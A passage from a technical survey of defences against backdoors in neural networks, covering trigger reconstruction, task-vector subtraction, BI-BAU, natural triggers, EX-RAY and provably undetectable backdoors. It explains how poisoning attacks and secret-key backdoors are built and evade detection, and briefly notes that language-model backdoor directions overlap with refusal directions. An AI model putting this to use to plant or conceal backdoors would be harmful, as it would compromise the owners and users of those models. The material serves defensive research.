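| ViT-B/32 | BadNets | 61.69% / 84.48% | 59.28% / 0.38% | 60.29% / 0.33% |
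| ViT-B/32 | Blended | 61.39% / 99.67% | 60.46% / 0.09% | 55.56% / 0.90% |
| ViT-B/32 | WaNet | 61.32% / 93.12% | 60.14% / 0.05% | 56.85% / 0.64% |
| ViT-B/32 | SIG | 61.36% / 99.01% | 59.02% / 0.42% | 55.41% / 5.43% |
| ViT-L/14 | BadNets | 74.89% / 99.93% | 74.16% / 0.14% | 74.26% / 15.28% |
| ViT-L/14 | Blended | 74.76% / 99.94% | 74.25% / 0.19% | 73.68% / 1.20% |
| ViT-L/14 | WaNet | 74.76% / 99.80% | 74.08% / 0.19% | 74.42% / 0.00% |

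Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate. A reconstructed trigger was often good enough for unlearning, even against Blended and WaNet, which don't use a patch. In the smaller model, though, using it instead of the real trigger lowered accuracy by a further three to five points for every attack except BadNets. In the larger model, the BadNets attack still succeeded 15% of the time.

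The search can point to the wrong target class. In the SIG row, the poisoned model classified images with the reconstructed pattern as "television", but the real target was "banana". The original, unpoisoned CLIP also classified them as "television", so the search had found a bias that existed before the poisoning. Abdelraheem and colleagues identified the real target by finding the class whose score had risen most between the original model and the poisoned one. They could do this because anyone can download the original CLIP, but the owner of a custom network may have no clean version to compare it with.

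BadCLIP was an even worse case because DECREE doesn't detect it at all. The subtraction worked well against it when the defender had real triggered images, so the difficulty was in finding the trigger.

Pawlak and colleagues tried to do without the search. In their method, the defender plants a simple backdoor, such as one triggered by a white square, computes its vector, and subtracts that vector from a model suspected of containing a different backdoor. They report that this weakens unknown attacks in merged models and attribute the effect to similarities between backdoor vectors. For BadMerging and BadNets, the cosine similarity was between 0.50 and 0.67, where 1 would mean identical directions. Some of that similarity may arise because vectors computed by subtracting the same clean model share its random variations, which alone could produce a similarity of about 0.5. Merging also dilutes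 an attack, and in one of their standard tests only one of the ten combined models had a backdoor. Subtracting the white-square vector may therefore be less effective on a single model with a backdoor at full strength.

### Subtracting only the part that doesn't overlap

The losses from borrowed and reconstructed vectors suggest that a trigger vector often contains some of the clean task. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) points out that disentanglement can come from the pre-trained model or from how the vectors are constructed. A defender may therefore be able to construct a better vector.

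Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026), in *Unmerge*, offer one way to do it. They note that training on two kinds of data together doesn't simply add up two separate changes, so they look for the part of the total change τ that it would be best to subtract. For each layer, they find the main directions that its inputs take on the data to forget and on the data to keep. They then choose the change $\tau_F$ to subtract by minimising

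$$\|(\tau-\tau_F)P_F\|^2+\lambda\|\tau_F P_R\|^2+\gamma\|\tau_F\|^2$$

where $P_F$ and $P_R$ pick out the forget and keep directions. The first term removes whatever acts on the forget directions. The second protects the keep directions, and the third stops the subtraction from growing too large. Where the directions overlap, λ decides which side wins.

The protective second term accounted for almost all of the improvement over just removing the forget directions. Tang and colleagues can also measure the overlap before they change anything. They found that some requests, such as forgetting a random selection of training examples, have no separate directions to remove. They tested the method on forgetting whole classes, so it isn't clear how well it would work on a backdoor. It would also still need triggered examples to find the forget directions.

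*Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) applies the same geometry, using task vectors to counter backdoors that become active only when someone rounds the weights to save memory. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) applied it to language models and found that the backdoor's direction overlapped with the directions involved in refusing harmful requests, so naively removing the backdoor's direction made the model less safe.

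### BI-BAU: opposing the backdoor without triggered examples

In their 2026 work on adversarial unlearning, Zhu and colleagues also treat the task and the backdoor as two directions, but give the defender only clean data. Their method is called BI-BAU, short for Blind Inversion-Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning. It describes the network's history as three tasks in a row: the clean task, the backdoor and the unlearning. If the weights after each are $\theta_c$, $\theta_b$ and $\theta_u$, the earlier definition of complete unlearning becomes

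$$f(x;\theta_u)=f(x;\theta_c)\quad\text{for every clean and every triggered } x$$

A purified model with an attack success rate of zero would still fail this test if the trigger now caused it to predict a different wrong class, or if it no longer classified the unusual cats correctly.

In practice, a backdoored network learns the clean task and the backdoor at the same time, and usually picks up the backdoor first. To justify changing the order, Zhu and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 in three ways: both tasks together, the backdoor first, and the clean task first. All three ended with similar accuracy and attack success rates. Zhu and colleagues ran this check only with BadNets, whose trigger patch has little to do with the clean task. A clean-label trigger would have been a harder test.

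#### What the update should do

The theory treats the network as linear in its weights, using the same neural tangent kernel approximation as Selective Amnesia. Let $g(x)$ be the gradient for input $x$, which lists how sensitive the output is to each weight. The difference between the purified and never-backdoored models' outputs is then

$$g(x)\cdot\big[(\theta_b-\theta_c)+(\theta_u-\theta_b)\big]$$

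The first bracket is the change the backdoor makes, and the second is the change unlearning makes. On triggered inputs, the two must cancel, which they do if unlearning moves the weights in the opposite direction to the backdoor. On clean inputs, Zhu and colleagues assume that the backdoor had no effect, so unlearning must have none either. The unlearning update must therefore be orthogonal to the clean task, meaning that its inner product with the clean gradients is zero.

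They present exact opposition as necessary, but it is only sufficient, because many other updates could cancel the backdoor's effect on a limited set of triggered inputs. Orthogonality isn't necessary either. An update that exactly reversed the backdoor's would restore $\theta_c$ and everything the clean model knew, whatever the angle between the two tasks. Orthogonality is useful because a defender who goes too far or not far enough doesn't change any clean answers, whereas the same mistake lowers clean accuracy if the directions overlap.

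#### Standing in for the missing clean model

A defender who has no triggered inputs has to create training examples that play the same role. As described earlier, these must be examples that a never-backdoored model would classify correctly but the backdoored model would assign to the target class.

The defender has no clean model to check this with, so BI-BAU uses the network under repair as a running estimate. It alternates between two steps, following a standard statistical procedure called expectation-maximisation. The first step searches for changed images $\tilde x$ that suit the current estimate. The second trains the network on those images with their correct labels, which should bring the estimate closer to a clean model. The search maximises

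$$-\ell\big(f(\tilde x;\theta_b),y_t\big)-\lambda_1\ell_{\text{kd}}+\lambda_2\ell_{\text{prior}}$$

The first term rewards images that the original backdoored network assigns to the target class $y_t$. If the defender doesn't know that class, they can reward any wrong answer instead. The second term, $\ell_{\text{kd}}$, is small when the current network gives the correct label and responds to the changed image much as the backdoored network responded to the unchanged one. The third term pushes the image's internal features in the backdoor's direction.

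This estimate is poor at the start because the network under repair is still the backdoored network, so the search requires one network to give both the target class and the correct one. The two networks differ enough to satisfy both conditions only after some repair. Shared Adversarial Unlearning does nearly the opposite and looks for changes that still fool the network under repair. BI-BAU favours images that the current network already classifies correctly, which protects the task but may leave less to correct.

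#### The angle parameter k

The third term controls how much of the original image's content the search may sacrifice. For the network's last layer, the gradient with respect to the weights is simply the vector of features $z(x)$ that reaches it, so the change in features can stand in for the direction of the unlearning update. If $w_b$ and $w$ are the original and current last-layer weights,

$$\ell_{\text{prior}}=\big\langle z(\tilde x)-z(x),\,w_b-w\big\rangle-\cos\!\big(\beta+k\tfrac{\pi}{2}\big)$$

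where β is the angle between the change in features and the clean features. The first part rewards changes that follow the estimated backdoor direction. The second is largest when β equals 180° − 90° × k. At k = 1 the preferred angle is 90°, so the change leaves the clean features alone. At k = 0 it is 180°, so the change works directly against them.

In tests on several attacks, raising k generally improved clean accuracy but also left more of the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues set k to 0.8 (an angle of 108°) for most attacks, 0.4 (144°) for Refool, and 0.2 (162°) for SIG, Narcissus and two attacks designed to mix triggered and clean features. For the harder attacks, the search is meant to suppress clean features, because the trigger may depend on them.

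#### What the two Fisher penalties protect and erase

When it trains the network on the changed images, BI-BAU adds two penalties based on Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the network's outputs on some data depend on each weight. With $d=\theta_b-\theta$ as the distance moved from the backdoored weights, they are

$$\ell_{\text{ewc}}=d^{\top}F_c\,d,\qquad \ell_{\text{inv}}=\frac{1}{1+d^{\top}F_u\,d}$$

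$F_c$ measures importance on clean data, so the first penalty grows when training moves weights that matter for the task. BAERASER protects important weights in much the same way. $F_u$ measures importance on the changed images, and the second penalty starts at 1 and shrinks as training moves the weights that matter for them. This penalty can't fall below zero, so there is a limit to how much moving those weights further can reduce the loss, unlike in gradient ascent. The second penalty doesn't specify which way the weights should move, so their direction depends on training with the correct labels.

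If a weight matters for both clean and backdoored images, the penalties conflict. For the harder attacks, Zhu and colleagues cut the protective penalty to a hundredth of its usual strength, which favours erasing the backdoor over preserving the clean task.

They tested the parts by adding them to ordinary adversarial unlearning and averaged the results over four attacks on CIFAR-10. The protective parts are $\ell_{\text{kd}}$ and $\ell_{\text{ewc}}$, and the erasing parts are $\ell_{\text{prior}}$ and $\ell_{\text{inv}}$.

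| Version | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial unlearning | 85.1% | 5.3% |
| With protective parts only | 87.1% | 10.2% |
| With erasing parts only | 80.8% | 3.0% |
| With both (BI-BAU) | 84.2% | 1.6% |

For BadNets, the protective parts alone raised the attack success rate from 17.3% to 40.1%. This fits the concern that choosing images that look normal to the current network leaves too little to unlearn. The full method removed more of the backdoor than either set of parts alone, and kept clean accuracy within one percentage point of the ordinary version.

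#### How well the assumptions hold

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested the linear approximation on CLIP by fine-tuning the model normally and applying the resulting weight changes to a linear version of it. For ViT-B/32, adding eight task vectors gave an average accuracy of 71.4% in the real model and 57.1% in the linear one, so fine-tuning had used non-linear effects that the approximation leaves out. This doesn't affect TBAR, because weight disentanglement doesn't require linearity. The derivation of BI-BAU does require it, and Zhu and colleagues apply the method to CLIP and to networks they trained from scratch for 200 passes through the data. BI-BAU's equations are therefore better read as motivation for the design than as a guarantee that it works.

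Whether the clean task and the backdoor are nearly orthogonal also depends on the attack. A backdoored network can label clean images correctly even if the attack has changed how it computes those labels, so normal clean accuracy doesn't prove that the tasks are orthogonal. Zhu and colleagues accept that the assumption fails for some attacks. They designed one that pulls the features of triggered images towards those of the target class. BI-BAU still removed this backdoor, but clean accuracy fell by about 17.6 points.

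Otherwise the method did well in their experiments. It kept attack success rates low against clean-label attacks that defeated most other defences, and it left little for an attacker to reactivate. But they chose k, the learning rate and the strength of the protective penalty based on the type of attack, and a defender with only clean data has no obvious way to tell whether the backdoor came from BadNets or Narcissus.

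## Why no line can be drawn without assumptions

BI-BAU needs different settings for different attacks, pruning relies on a signature, and trigger inversion relies on a guess about what triggers look like. Khaddaj and colleagues argued in 2023 that no method can avoid such guesses. A trigger is one more feature of the data, and a defender can't distinguish it from the other features without assuming something about the data or the attack.

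### A trigger as an ordinary feature

Earlier defenders often treated poisoned examples as outliers. They borrowed the idea from robust statistics, which studies how to draw conclusions from data that someone has partly corrupted. Its methods work because the statistician assumes something about the honest data. If adult heights are assumed to follow a bell curve, for instance, a recorded height of four metres is almost certainly an error. Nobody has a comparable mathematical description of photographs, so a defender can't say in general which pictures are too odd to be genuine.

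To show the difficulty, Khaddaj and colleagues used hats as a trigger. They generated images of hats and pasted them onto varying numbers of cat pictures in ImageNet. They didn't change the labels, so every altered picture was still correctly labelled "cat". After training, adding a hat to a picture from another class pushed the network's answer towards "cat".

An attacker made this dataset, but a photographer who enjoyed dressing up cats could have produced one just like it. A defence that looks only at the data has to treat both cases the same way, so it will either throw away the photographer's genuine pictures or miss the attack.

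Khaddaj and colleagues' other example involves no attacker at training time. Adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a network trained on unaltered ImageNet pictures classify the picture as "tennis ball". They also mention an earlier finding that deer antlers do the same for the class "deer" on CIFAR-10. Both features work as triggers and are also good evidence for their class.

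The argument applies to a defender who assumes nothing. A red square pasted onto dogs may still be easy to find, and many defences do find it. But a defence's success shows that its assumption held for the attacks tested, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

### Four kinds of assumption

Khaddaj and colleagues sorted existing defences by what they assume, and described how each assumption can fail.

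- Some defenders assume that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in the network's internal features. An attacker who knows this can design the poison so that the groups mix, as Adaptive-Blend does.
- Others assume something about the trigger's shape or size, as Neural Cleanse does. The hat breaks that assumption, because it is fairly large and looks natural.
- A third assumption is that poisoned examples don't help the network classify clean ones. Well-made clean-label attacks can break it, because their altered pictures are still genuine examples of the target class.
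- It is also possible to assume that features common in the clean data are enough for good accuracy. The defender can then train many networks on separate parts of the data and let them vote, so that an attacker who alters only a few examples affects only a few votes. But many useful features are rare, and networks trained this way lose accuracy unless the defender settles for protection against very little poison.

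Unlearning methods rely on similar assumptions. BTI-DBF, for example, needs the trigger's features to be separate from the ones that clean images use.

### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Since some assumption is necessary, Khaddaj and colleagues looked for one that an attacker couldn't break without weakening the attack. They assumed that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data.

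They first define a feature's support, which is the set of training examples that have it. If φ(x) is 1 when input x has the feature and 0 when it doesn't, the support in a training set $S$ is

$$\Phi(S)=\{(x,y)\in S : \varphi(x)=1\}$$

For the red square, the support is every picture with a red square, including all the poisoned ones.

Strength measures how much one more such example changes the trained network. Suppose we train many networks on random subsets of the data. Let $g_\varphi(k)$ be the average score that these networks give to the labelled answer on examples with the feature, counting only networks that trained on exactly $k$ examples with the feature and not on the example under test. The strength at $k$ is

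$$s_\varphi(k)=g_\varphi(k+1)-g_\varphi(k)$$

For example, if the average score for "cat" on red-square pictures is 0.30 after training on ten of them and 0.34 after eleven, the strength at ten is the difference, 0.04. Grass appears in pictures of many classes, so training on one more picture with grass would hardly change the scores.

If $p$ examples contain the trigger and each subset includes a fraction α of the data, a subset will contain about α$p$ of them. The assumption is that at this point the trigger $\varphi_p$ is stronger than every other feature with the same amount of support, by some margin δ:

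$$s_{\varphi_p}(\alpha p)\;\ge\;\delta+s_\varphi(\alpha p)$$

An attack works only if poisoning changes how the network responds to the trigger. Without poisoned examples, the network should rarely give the attacker's answer to triggered inputs, so the score $g_{\varphi_p}(0)$ is low, while $g_{\varphi_p}(p)$ is high after a successful attack. The score must therefore rise steeply somewhere between 0 and $p$. If some natural feature were stronger than the attacker's trigger, it would make a better trigger, and there would be no reason for a defence to flag the attacker's first.

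This reasoning shows only that the score rises steeply somewhere between 0 and $p$, but the assumption requires a steep rise at α$p$. The reasoning also doesn't rule out strong natural features. Khaddaj and colleagues themselves give the example of a rare dog breed, where a few extra pictures quickly improve accuracy.

#### Testing the assumption

Khaddaj and colleagues tested eight attacks on CIFAR-10, training 100,000 networks for each. They computed a feature-strength score for each training picture and measured how well it separated poisoned pictures from clean ones. Guessing would give 50%, and the result was 97% or higher in seven settings.

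In the eighth, with wrong labels on 5% of the data, it was only 60.9%. The training set contained 2,500 poisoned pictures, so a random half contained about 1,250, enough that one more made almost no difference. When they trained on random 30% subsets instead, the result rose to 99.3%. A very heavily poisoned dataset can therefore make the trigger look weak. They found the cause by looking at how the networks treated the poisoned pictures, but a real defender doesn't know which pictures those are.

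To find the poisoned pictures without knowing the trigger, they estimated how much each training picture affects the network's answer on every other picture. Poisoned pictures reinforce one another, so they searched for the group with the strongest mutual effects. An exact search would take too long, so they used an approximate one. They usually removed the 10% of pictures with the highest scores and trained a new network on the rest.

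The table compares this with two defences that rely on different assumptions. It gives the network's accuracy on triggered images, counting the true label as correct.

| Attack | No defence | Assumes separate groups | Assumes poison doesn't help on clean data | Assumes strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, 5% poison | 10.7% | 13.3% | 85.2% | 83.7% |
| Clean-label with adversarial changes, 5% poison | 41.9% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
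| Clean-label without them, 10% poison | 52.1% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

The other two defences each did well on some attacks and badly on others. In all eight settings, the strongest-feature defence brought accuracy on triggered images to within a point of that on clean images, but it lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 points. Some of that loss probably comes from discarding clean images along with the poisoned ones.

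### From poisoned data to a poisoned network

Khaddaj and colleagues consider a defender who has the whole training set and wants to find the poisoned examples in it. A defender who is unlearning a backdoor usually can't do this, but the indistinguishability argument still applies. The attacker's pictures of cats in hats could be identical to the photographer's, and training on them with the same random choices would then produce identical networks. No procedure that uses only the network can remove the response to the hat in one case and keep it in the other.

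Feature strength is harder to carry over because measuring it means retraining the network with different numbers of poisoned examples. A defender with only the network can measure how much a feature changes the network's answers, which is a different quantity. In the cat classifier, b and c both have a weight of 4, so measuring their effects can't show which one came from an attacker.

A trusted clean set gives the defender information that is not in the network. If it includes dogs in hats, labelled "dog", a network with the hat backdoor will misclassify them, and further training can correct this. If it includes no hats, it gives no reason to keep or remove the hat rule, as with c in the cat classifier. If it includes many cats in hats but no other animals in them, it favours keeping the hat rule, even if an attacker planted the rule. The set will also favour keeping the link between tennis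 balls and the label "tennis ball".

A defender with a clean set still has to make an assumption, though a different one. They must decide what to do about features the set doesn't cover, and what the right answer is for inputs unlike any in the set, such as a stop sign with a sticker. Adversarial unlearning assumes that a small change to a picture leaves its true label the same. That is reasonable for a sticker, but less so for a few strokes that give a dog cat ears.

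### Backdoors that nobody planted

Natural backdoors like the tennis ball seem to be common. In *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024) searched 54 normally trained models from public sources, 40 for images and 14 for text. They found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model.

One study counted a pattern as a backdoor if it met four conditions: the model is accurate on clean inputs, the pattern makes it give a chosen wrong answer, the same pattern works on most inputs, and a person would still classify the altered inputs as before. None of these conditions depends on where the pattern came from. For each of 20 known attacks, the researchers identified the kind of change the attacker makes to inputs, then searched for a change of the same kind, no larger than the attacker's, that works as a backdoor in clean models.

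An ImageNet model from the official PyTorch website assigned 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images to one class when a patch covering 0.9% of the picture was added. In the poisoned model used for comparison, the patch covered 4.6%. In a text model that judges reviews, the single word "tomatoes" flipped the verdict on 90% of the test samples.

The table shows how often natural triggers of different kinds worked, averaged over 20 clean CIFAR-10 models. Guessing would produce about 10%.

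| Kind of trigger | Average attack success rate in clean models |
|---|---|
| Half of another image | 99.95% |
| Small patch | 88.3% |
| Faint overlay (as in Blended) | 86.4% |
| Reflection (as in Refool) | 79.7% |
| Stripes (as in SIG) | 68.7% |
| Warp (as in WaNet) | 31.5% |

The top row is weak evidence, since replacing half a picture may well change what a person sees in it too. Tao and colleagues explain the result for warps by saying that such distortions don't happen in the real world, so clean data don't train the network to respond to them. If so, a WaNet trigger is close to feature c in the cat classifier, while patches and overlays can use features that the network learned for its task.

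Most of these backdoors seem to come from the data. Tao and colleagues searched for triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 models at once, then tried them on other models of different designs. Most of the triggers still worked more than 70% of the time. The team also trained three models, each on a different random 80% of the data, and triggers from one worked on the others 81% to 96% of the time.

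Natural triggers also depend on the network's design. One trigger found in a vision transformer looked like the target class. It worked 80.4% of the time in that network and 72.4% of the time in a convolutional network. Triggers from the convolutional network were mostly random-looking pixels and rarely worked in the transformer. Some natural triggers therefore contain features that people would recognise, while others exploit details that only certain networks use.

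The problem also arises outside pictures and reviews. In *PELICAN*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues studied similar backdoors in normally trained models that analyse compiled programs.

A working trigger therefore doesn't prove that a model was attacked, and Zhao and colleagues argued when they proposed UMA that the trigger's size may not show whether it was. Tao, Wang and colleagues pointed out in an earlier version of their 2024 study, *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, that natural triggers are sometimes smaller than the ones attackers use.

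### Telling injected triggers from natural ones

*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) tried to separate natural triggers from attackers' triggers by comparing features instead of trigger size. In one clean ImageNet model, a 25-by-25-pixel patch resembling a junco's eyes and beak made the network label 78% of hummingbirds as juncos. A natural trigger like this should use the same features that normally distinguish the two classes, while an attacker's trigger should use others.

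EX-RAY takes a trigger that another method has reconstructed, along with clean pictures of the victim class $V$ and the target class $T$. It then looks for the smallest set of features that separates the classes. Let $g(x)$ be the features in some layer, $h$ the rest of the network, and $M$ a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each feature. For a picture $x_V$ of the victim class and $x_T$ of the target class, the mask must satisfy

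$$h\big((1-M)\odot g(x_V)+M\odot g(x_T)\big)=T,\qquad h\big((1-M)\odot g(x_T)+M\odot g(x_V)\big)=V$$

Swapping the features in the mask must therefore swap the network's answers. Both conditions matter because a picture can move to the target class by gaining features of that class or losing features of its own.

The procedure then finds a second mask in the same way, comparing victim pictures without the trigger to the same pictures with it. If $M_1$ separates the classes and $M_2$ separates pictures with and without the trigger, EX-RAY counts the trigger as natural when the masks overlap enough:

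$$\textstyle\sum\min(M_1,M_2)\;>\;\beta\,\min\big(\sum M_1,\sum M_2\big)$$

where β sets how much overlap is enough. It also accepts a trigger as natural if each mask can do the other's job.

In the cat classifier, swapping b alone between a dog and an ordinary cat swaps their labels, so the first mask contains only b. A trigger that sets c gives a second mask containing only c. The masks don't overlap, so EX-RAY counts the trigger as injected. It counts a trigger that sets b as natural, even if an attacker planted it, because that trigger gives the same mask as the classes do. EX-RAY replaces the assumption that triggers are small with the assumption that they don't use the target class's own features.

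That assumption worked fairly well in a public competition to detect backdoored models. In one round, a detector called ABS flagged 254 of 276 models with patch backdoors and 218 of 552 clean ones. Adding EX-RAY cut the false alarms to 19 and the correct detections to 198. Across the tests, EX-RAY removed 78% to 100% of false alarms and lost up to 30% of correct detections.

EX-RAY's failures follow from this assumption. In one model, two classes of traffic sign differed mainly in whether their border was red or white, and the attacker's trigger was a red polygon, so EX-RAY treated it as natural. In another case, two clean classes looked so alike that almost any small disturbance could turn one into the other. The natural trigger therefore had little in common with either class, and EX-RAY treated it as injected.

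Liu and colleagues also trained backdoored networks so that triggered images had internal features like those of the target class. When training strongly enforced this similarity, catching every backdoored network meant falsely flagging 65% of clean ones. The attack also reduced the backdoored network's accuracy from 89% to 82%, so an owner might have noticed something wrong.

### Whether to keep a natural shortcut

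Suppose a defender could tell that a trigger was natural. They would still have to decide whether the network should forget it.

If the aim is to undo an attack, unlearning should keep the model's tendency to label pictures with antlers "deer". A never-poisoned model would still label many of them that way, so complete unlearning, as Zhu and colleagues define it, would leave that tendency in place.

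If the aim is to prevent anyone from controlling the network, it doesn't matter who created the trigger. Tao and colleagues argue that natural backdoors are as dangerous as planted ones, and that attackers can use them without tampering with the training data. Attackers do need access to the model and a few sample inputs to find the trigger.

There is limited evidence on what a model loses when a trigger is removed. Liu and colleagues applied the same unlearning procedure to five clean CIFAR-10 models with natural triggers and five backdoored models with planted triggers. They measured progress by how large a trigger had to be to work after unlearning.

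| Trigger | Clean accuracy | Average trigger size |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 88.7% → 85.9% | 25.8 → 60.2 |
| Planted | 86.4% → 85.4% | 19 → 97 |

Removing natural triggers reduced accuracy more and protected the network less. We would expect this if the natural triggers used task features, but the test covered only ten models.

Tao and colleagues found that Fine-Pruning and Adversarial Neuron Pruning hardly affected natural backdoors. They had more success with hardening, which repeatedly searches for working triggers and trains the network to resist them. Hardening a CIFAR-10 model against patches cut the success rate of natural patch triggers from 95.0% to 26.9% and clean accuracy from 93.1% to 91.0%. Triggers that replaced half the picture still worked every time.

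Networks lose little accuracy when hardened against patches, which suggests that they can often do without the low-level patterns that patch triggers exploit. An owner who cares about security has good reason to remove the network's reliance on these patterns, even if no attacker put it there. Antlers are different because a picture with antlers usually shows a deer, and the network may need them when the rest of the animal is hidden. Here it makes more sense to train the network to use other evidence as well than to make it ignore antlers. Some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable, as with the cats that have only b.

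### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Natural and planted triggers resemble each other, and an attacker can also hide a planted backdoor deliberately, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their scenario, a dishonest company trains a model for a client and keeps a secret key that lets it slightly change any input to get the answer it wants.

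They proved two results, which differ in what the client can examine. If the client can only submit inputs and look at the answers, an attacker can plant a backdoor in any model. Without the key, even someone with access to both the original and the backdoored version couldn't feasibly find an input on which the two differ. This assumes that digital signatures, which people already use to verify documents and software, are secure.

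A stronger result applies when the client can examine all the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the normal training procedure on the correct data and tampers only with its random starting values. No efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of model that learn from randomly chosen features, including a network with one hidden layer. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, including some about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) and some about finding hidden structure in random data.

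The stronger result rules out a universal signature for backdoors. If sensitive neurons or unusual weights reliably revealed every backdoor, a defender could use them as an efficient test, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no such test exists for some models. The result doesn't cover the deep networks used in most backdoor experiments, and it doesn't mean that BadNets is hard to detect.

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. For example, further training might damage it by accident. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their signature-based backdoors can survive such training, but left open how far the better-hidden ones can. They also proposed adding random noise to each input before classifying it. This works if the defender knows how large the attacker's changes to the input can be, but an attacker who knows about the noise can design larger changes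 to get past it. They called for more work on methods that neutralise backdoors without detecting them.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) took up that proposal in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. They compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see any and does no harm if there are none.

Their starting point is a technique from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers modulo 10, keeping only the last digit, so that 7 + 5 gives 2. It is wrong on a random 15% of inputs, and we don't know which. To add x and y, we can choose a random number u and compute

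$$P\big(P(x+u)+P(y-u)\big)$$

The two u's cancel, so the answer is x + y if all three calls are correct. For example, with x = 7, y = 5 and u = 8, working modulo 10, 7 + 8 gives 5 and 5 − 8 gives 7. Adding these results gives 2, the same as 7 + 5.

Each call is wrong 15% of the time, so the chance that at least one of the three is wrong is at most 45%. A single run is therefore right at least 55% of the time, and the most common answer over repeated runs with new values of u is usually right. With a modulus of 10 there are only ten possible values of u, so errors could cluster around one sum by chance. This becomes very unlikely as the modulus grows.

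An attacker might make P wrong only on the sum 7 + 5. The correction avoids this error without looking for it, because it queries P on random sums and almost never on 7 + 5 itself. To control the final answer, the attacker would have to corrupt P's answers to a large share of the random queries, and P would then fail an ordinary accuracy test.

#### What the repaired model must have in common with an honest one

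Many different machine learning models can be accurate on the same data, and Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as any malicious way of choosing among them. This definition covers a tax-fraud detector that secretly approves certain people's returns, even though there is no trigger to find.

Their definition of a successful repair starts from a range of clean models that the defender would trust, which depends only on the data. Let $G_{\text{ideal}}$ be the probability distribution over those models, and let $G_f$ be the distribution of repaired models when the defender starts from a suspect model $f$. For every $f$ that is accurate enough, the repair must satisfy

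$$\mathrm{TV}(G_f,\,G_{\text{ideal}})\le\mu$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event, and μ is tiny. If $f_1$ has a backdoor and $f_2$ doesn't, both repairs must be within μ of the same ideal, so they can differ from each other by at most 2μ. The defender gets essentially the same model whether or not there was a backdoor.

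With this approach, the defender keeps only what any sufficiently accurate model would have provided, and anything that depended on the attacker's choices disappears. The defender doesn't have to sort the suspect model's features into good and bad ones. Natural backdoors can survive, though. If honestly trained models all rely on antlers, a model repaired to match them will too.

#### Which tasks the theorems cover

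The strongest result covers tasks where the correct labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function. The inputs are lists of n values, each +1 or −1, and any function of them can be written as

$$f(x)=\sum_{S}\hat f(S)\prod_{i\in S}x_i$$

Each term is the product of the inputs in some set $S$, multiplied by a weight $\hat f(S)$. In a Fourier-heavy function, every weight is either zero or at least some number τ in absolute value. Examples include functions that depend on only a few inputs and shallow decision trees, which compute an answer from a short series of yes-or-no questions.

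The repair works because all accurate models give large weights to the same terms. Suppose τ is 0.6, and both the suspect model and the true function have an average squared error of at most 0.01. Their weights can differ by at most 0.2 on any term. A term that belongs in the true function therefore has a weight of at least 0.4 in the suspect model, and a term that doesn't belong has at most 0.2. The defender can query the suspect model to find the terms with weights above 0.3 and estimate those weights again from trusted data, so the attacker affects neither the list of terms nor the new weights.

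Goldwasser and colleagues also cover tasks where the labels are close to a linear or polynomial function of real numbers. The defender repairs one answer at a time. To get a trustworthy answer for an input $x^*$, the defender queries the model at random points on a line through $x^*$ and extends the trend in its answers to $x^*$. The defender repeats this with other lines and takes the median. Corrupting the model's answers at and around $x^*$ doesn't help an attacker, because most of the queried points are far away.

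Small errors grow when the defender extends the trend. For a linear function of n numbers, the basic method guarantees an answer within δ only if the model is within δ/(20n) on most inputs. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, so even if its label were a linear function of them, guaranteeing an answer within 1 would require the model to be within about 0.00002 on most pictures. An improved method reduces this growth if the noise in the true labels is harmless. For polynomials, the errors can grow much faster.

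#### Why the data still need an assumption

The repairs require the suspect model to be accurate and the correct labels to follow one of the patterns above. The defender can check the model's accuracy with a modest number of random examples, but in general has to assume that the labels follow such a pattern.

A repair that takes less work than training a new model needs some assumption of this kind. Suppose a coin toss decided the label of every input. Knowing the labels of a million inputs would then not help predict the next one, so the defender could not check a suspect answer against the others. The defender could learn from the suspect model only by asking about one input at a time, and collecting that many labelled examples would be just as good. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for defenders who can only query the model. They add that Christiano, Hilton and colleagues proved something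 similar in 2024 for defenders who can also read its weights, under cryptographic assumptions.

The theorems cover cases very different from image classification. The proofs require inputs spread evenly over all possible lists of +1 and −1, or over a simple region of space, whereas photographs occupy a tiny and irregular part of the space of possible pictures. Nobody has shown that the labels people give to photographs are close to a Fourier-heavy function or a low-degree polynomial. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence and leave open whether broader patterns in real data would allow the same kind of repair. They also suggest that a defender might do better by using the network's weights, which their own methods don't use.

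## How far trigger features and task features overlap

The four positions differ first on how often a trigger works through features that the task also needs. Abdelraheem and colleagues' CLIP results suggest that common triggers mostly don't work this way, while Khaddaj and colleagues hold that a trigger can be any feature. Researchers have tried to measure the overlap, and their results depend heavily on where in the network they look.

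### Measuring the angle between the two tasks

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested 14 attacks against 12 defences in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*. Every defence failed against at least one attack, and the team proposed two scores to explain why.

The orthogonality score compares the gradients of the two tasks' losses, which show how a training step on each task would move the weights. Zhang and colleagues average the gradient over a batch of clean images ($g_c$) and a batch of triggered ones ($g_b$), then compute the angle between them:

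$$\text{Orth}=\arccos\!\left(\frac{g_b\cdot g_c}{\|g_b\|\,\|g_c\|}\right)$$

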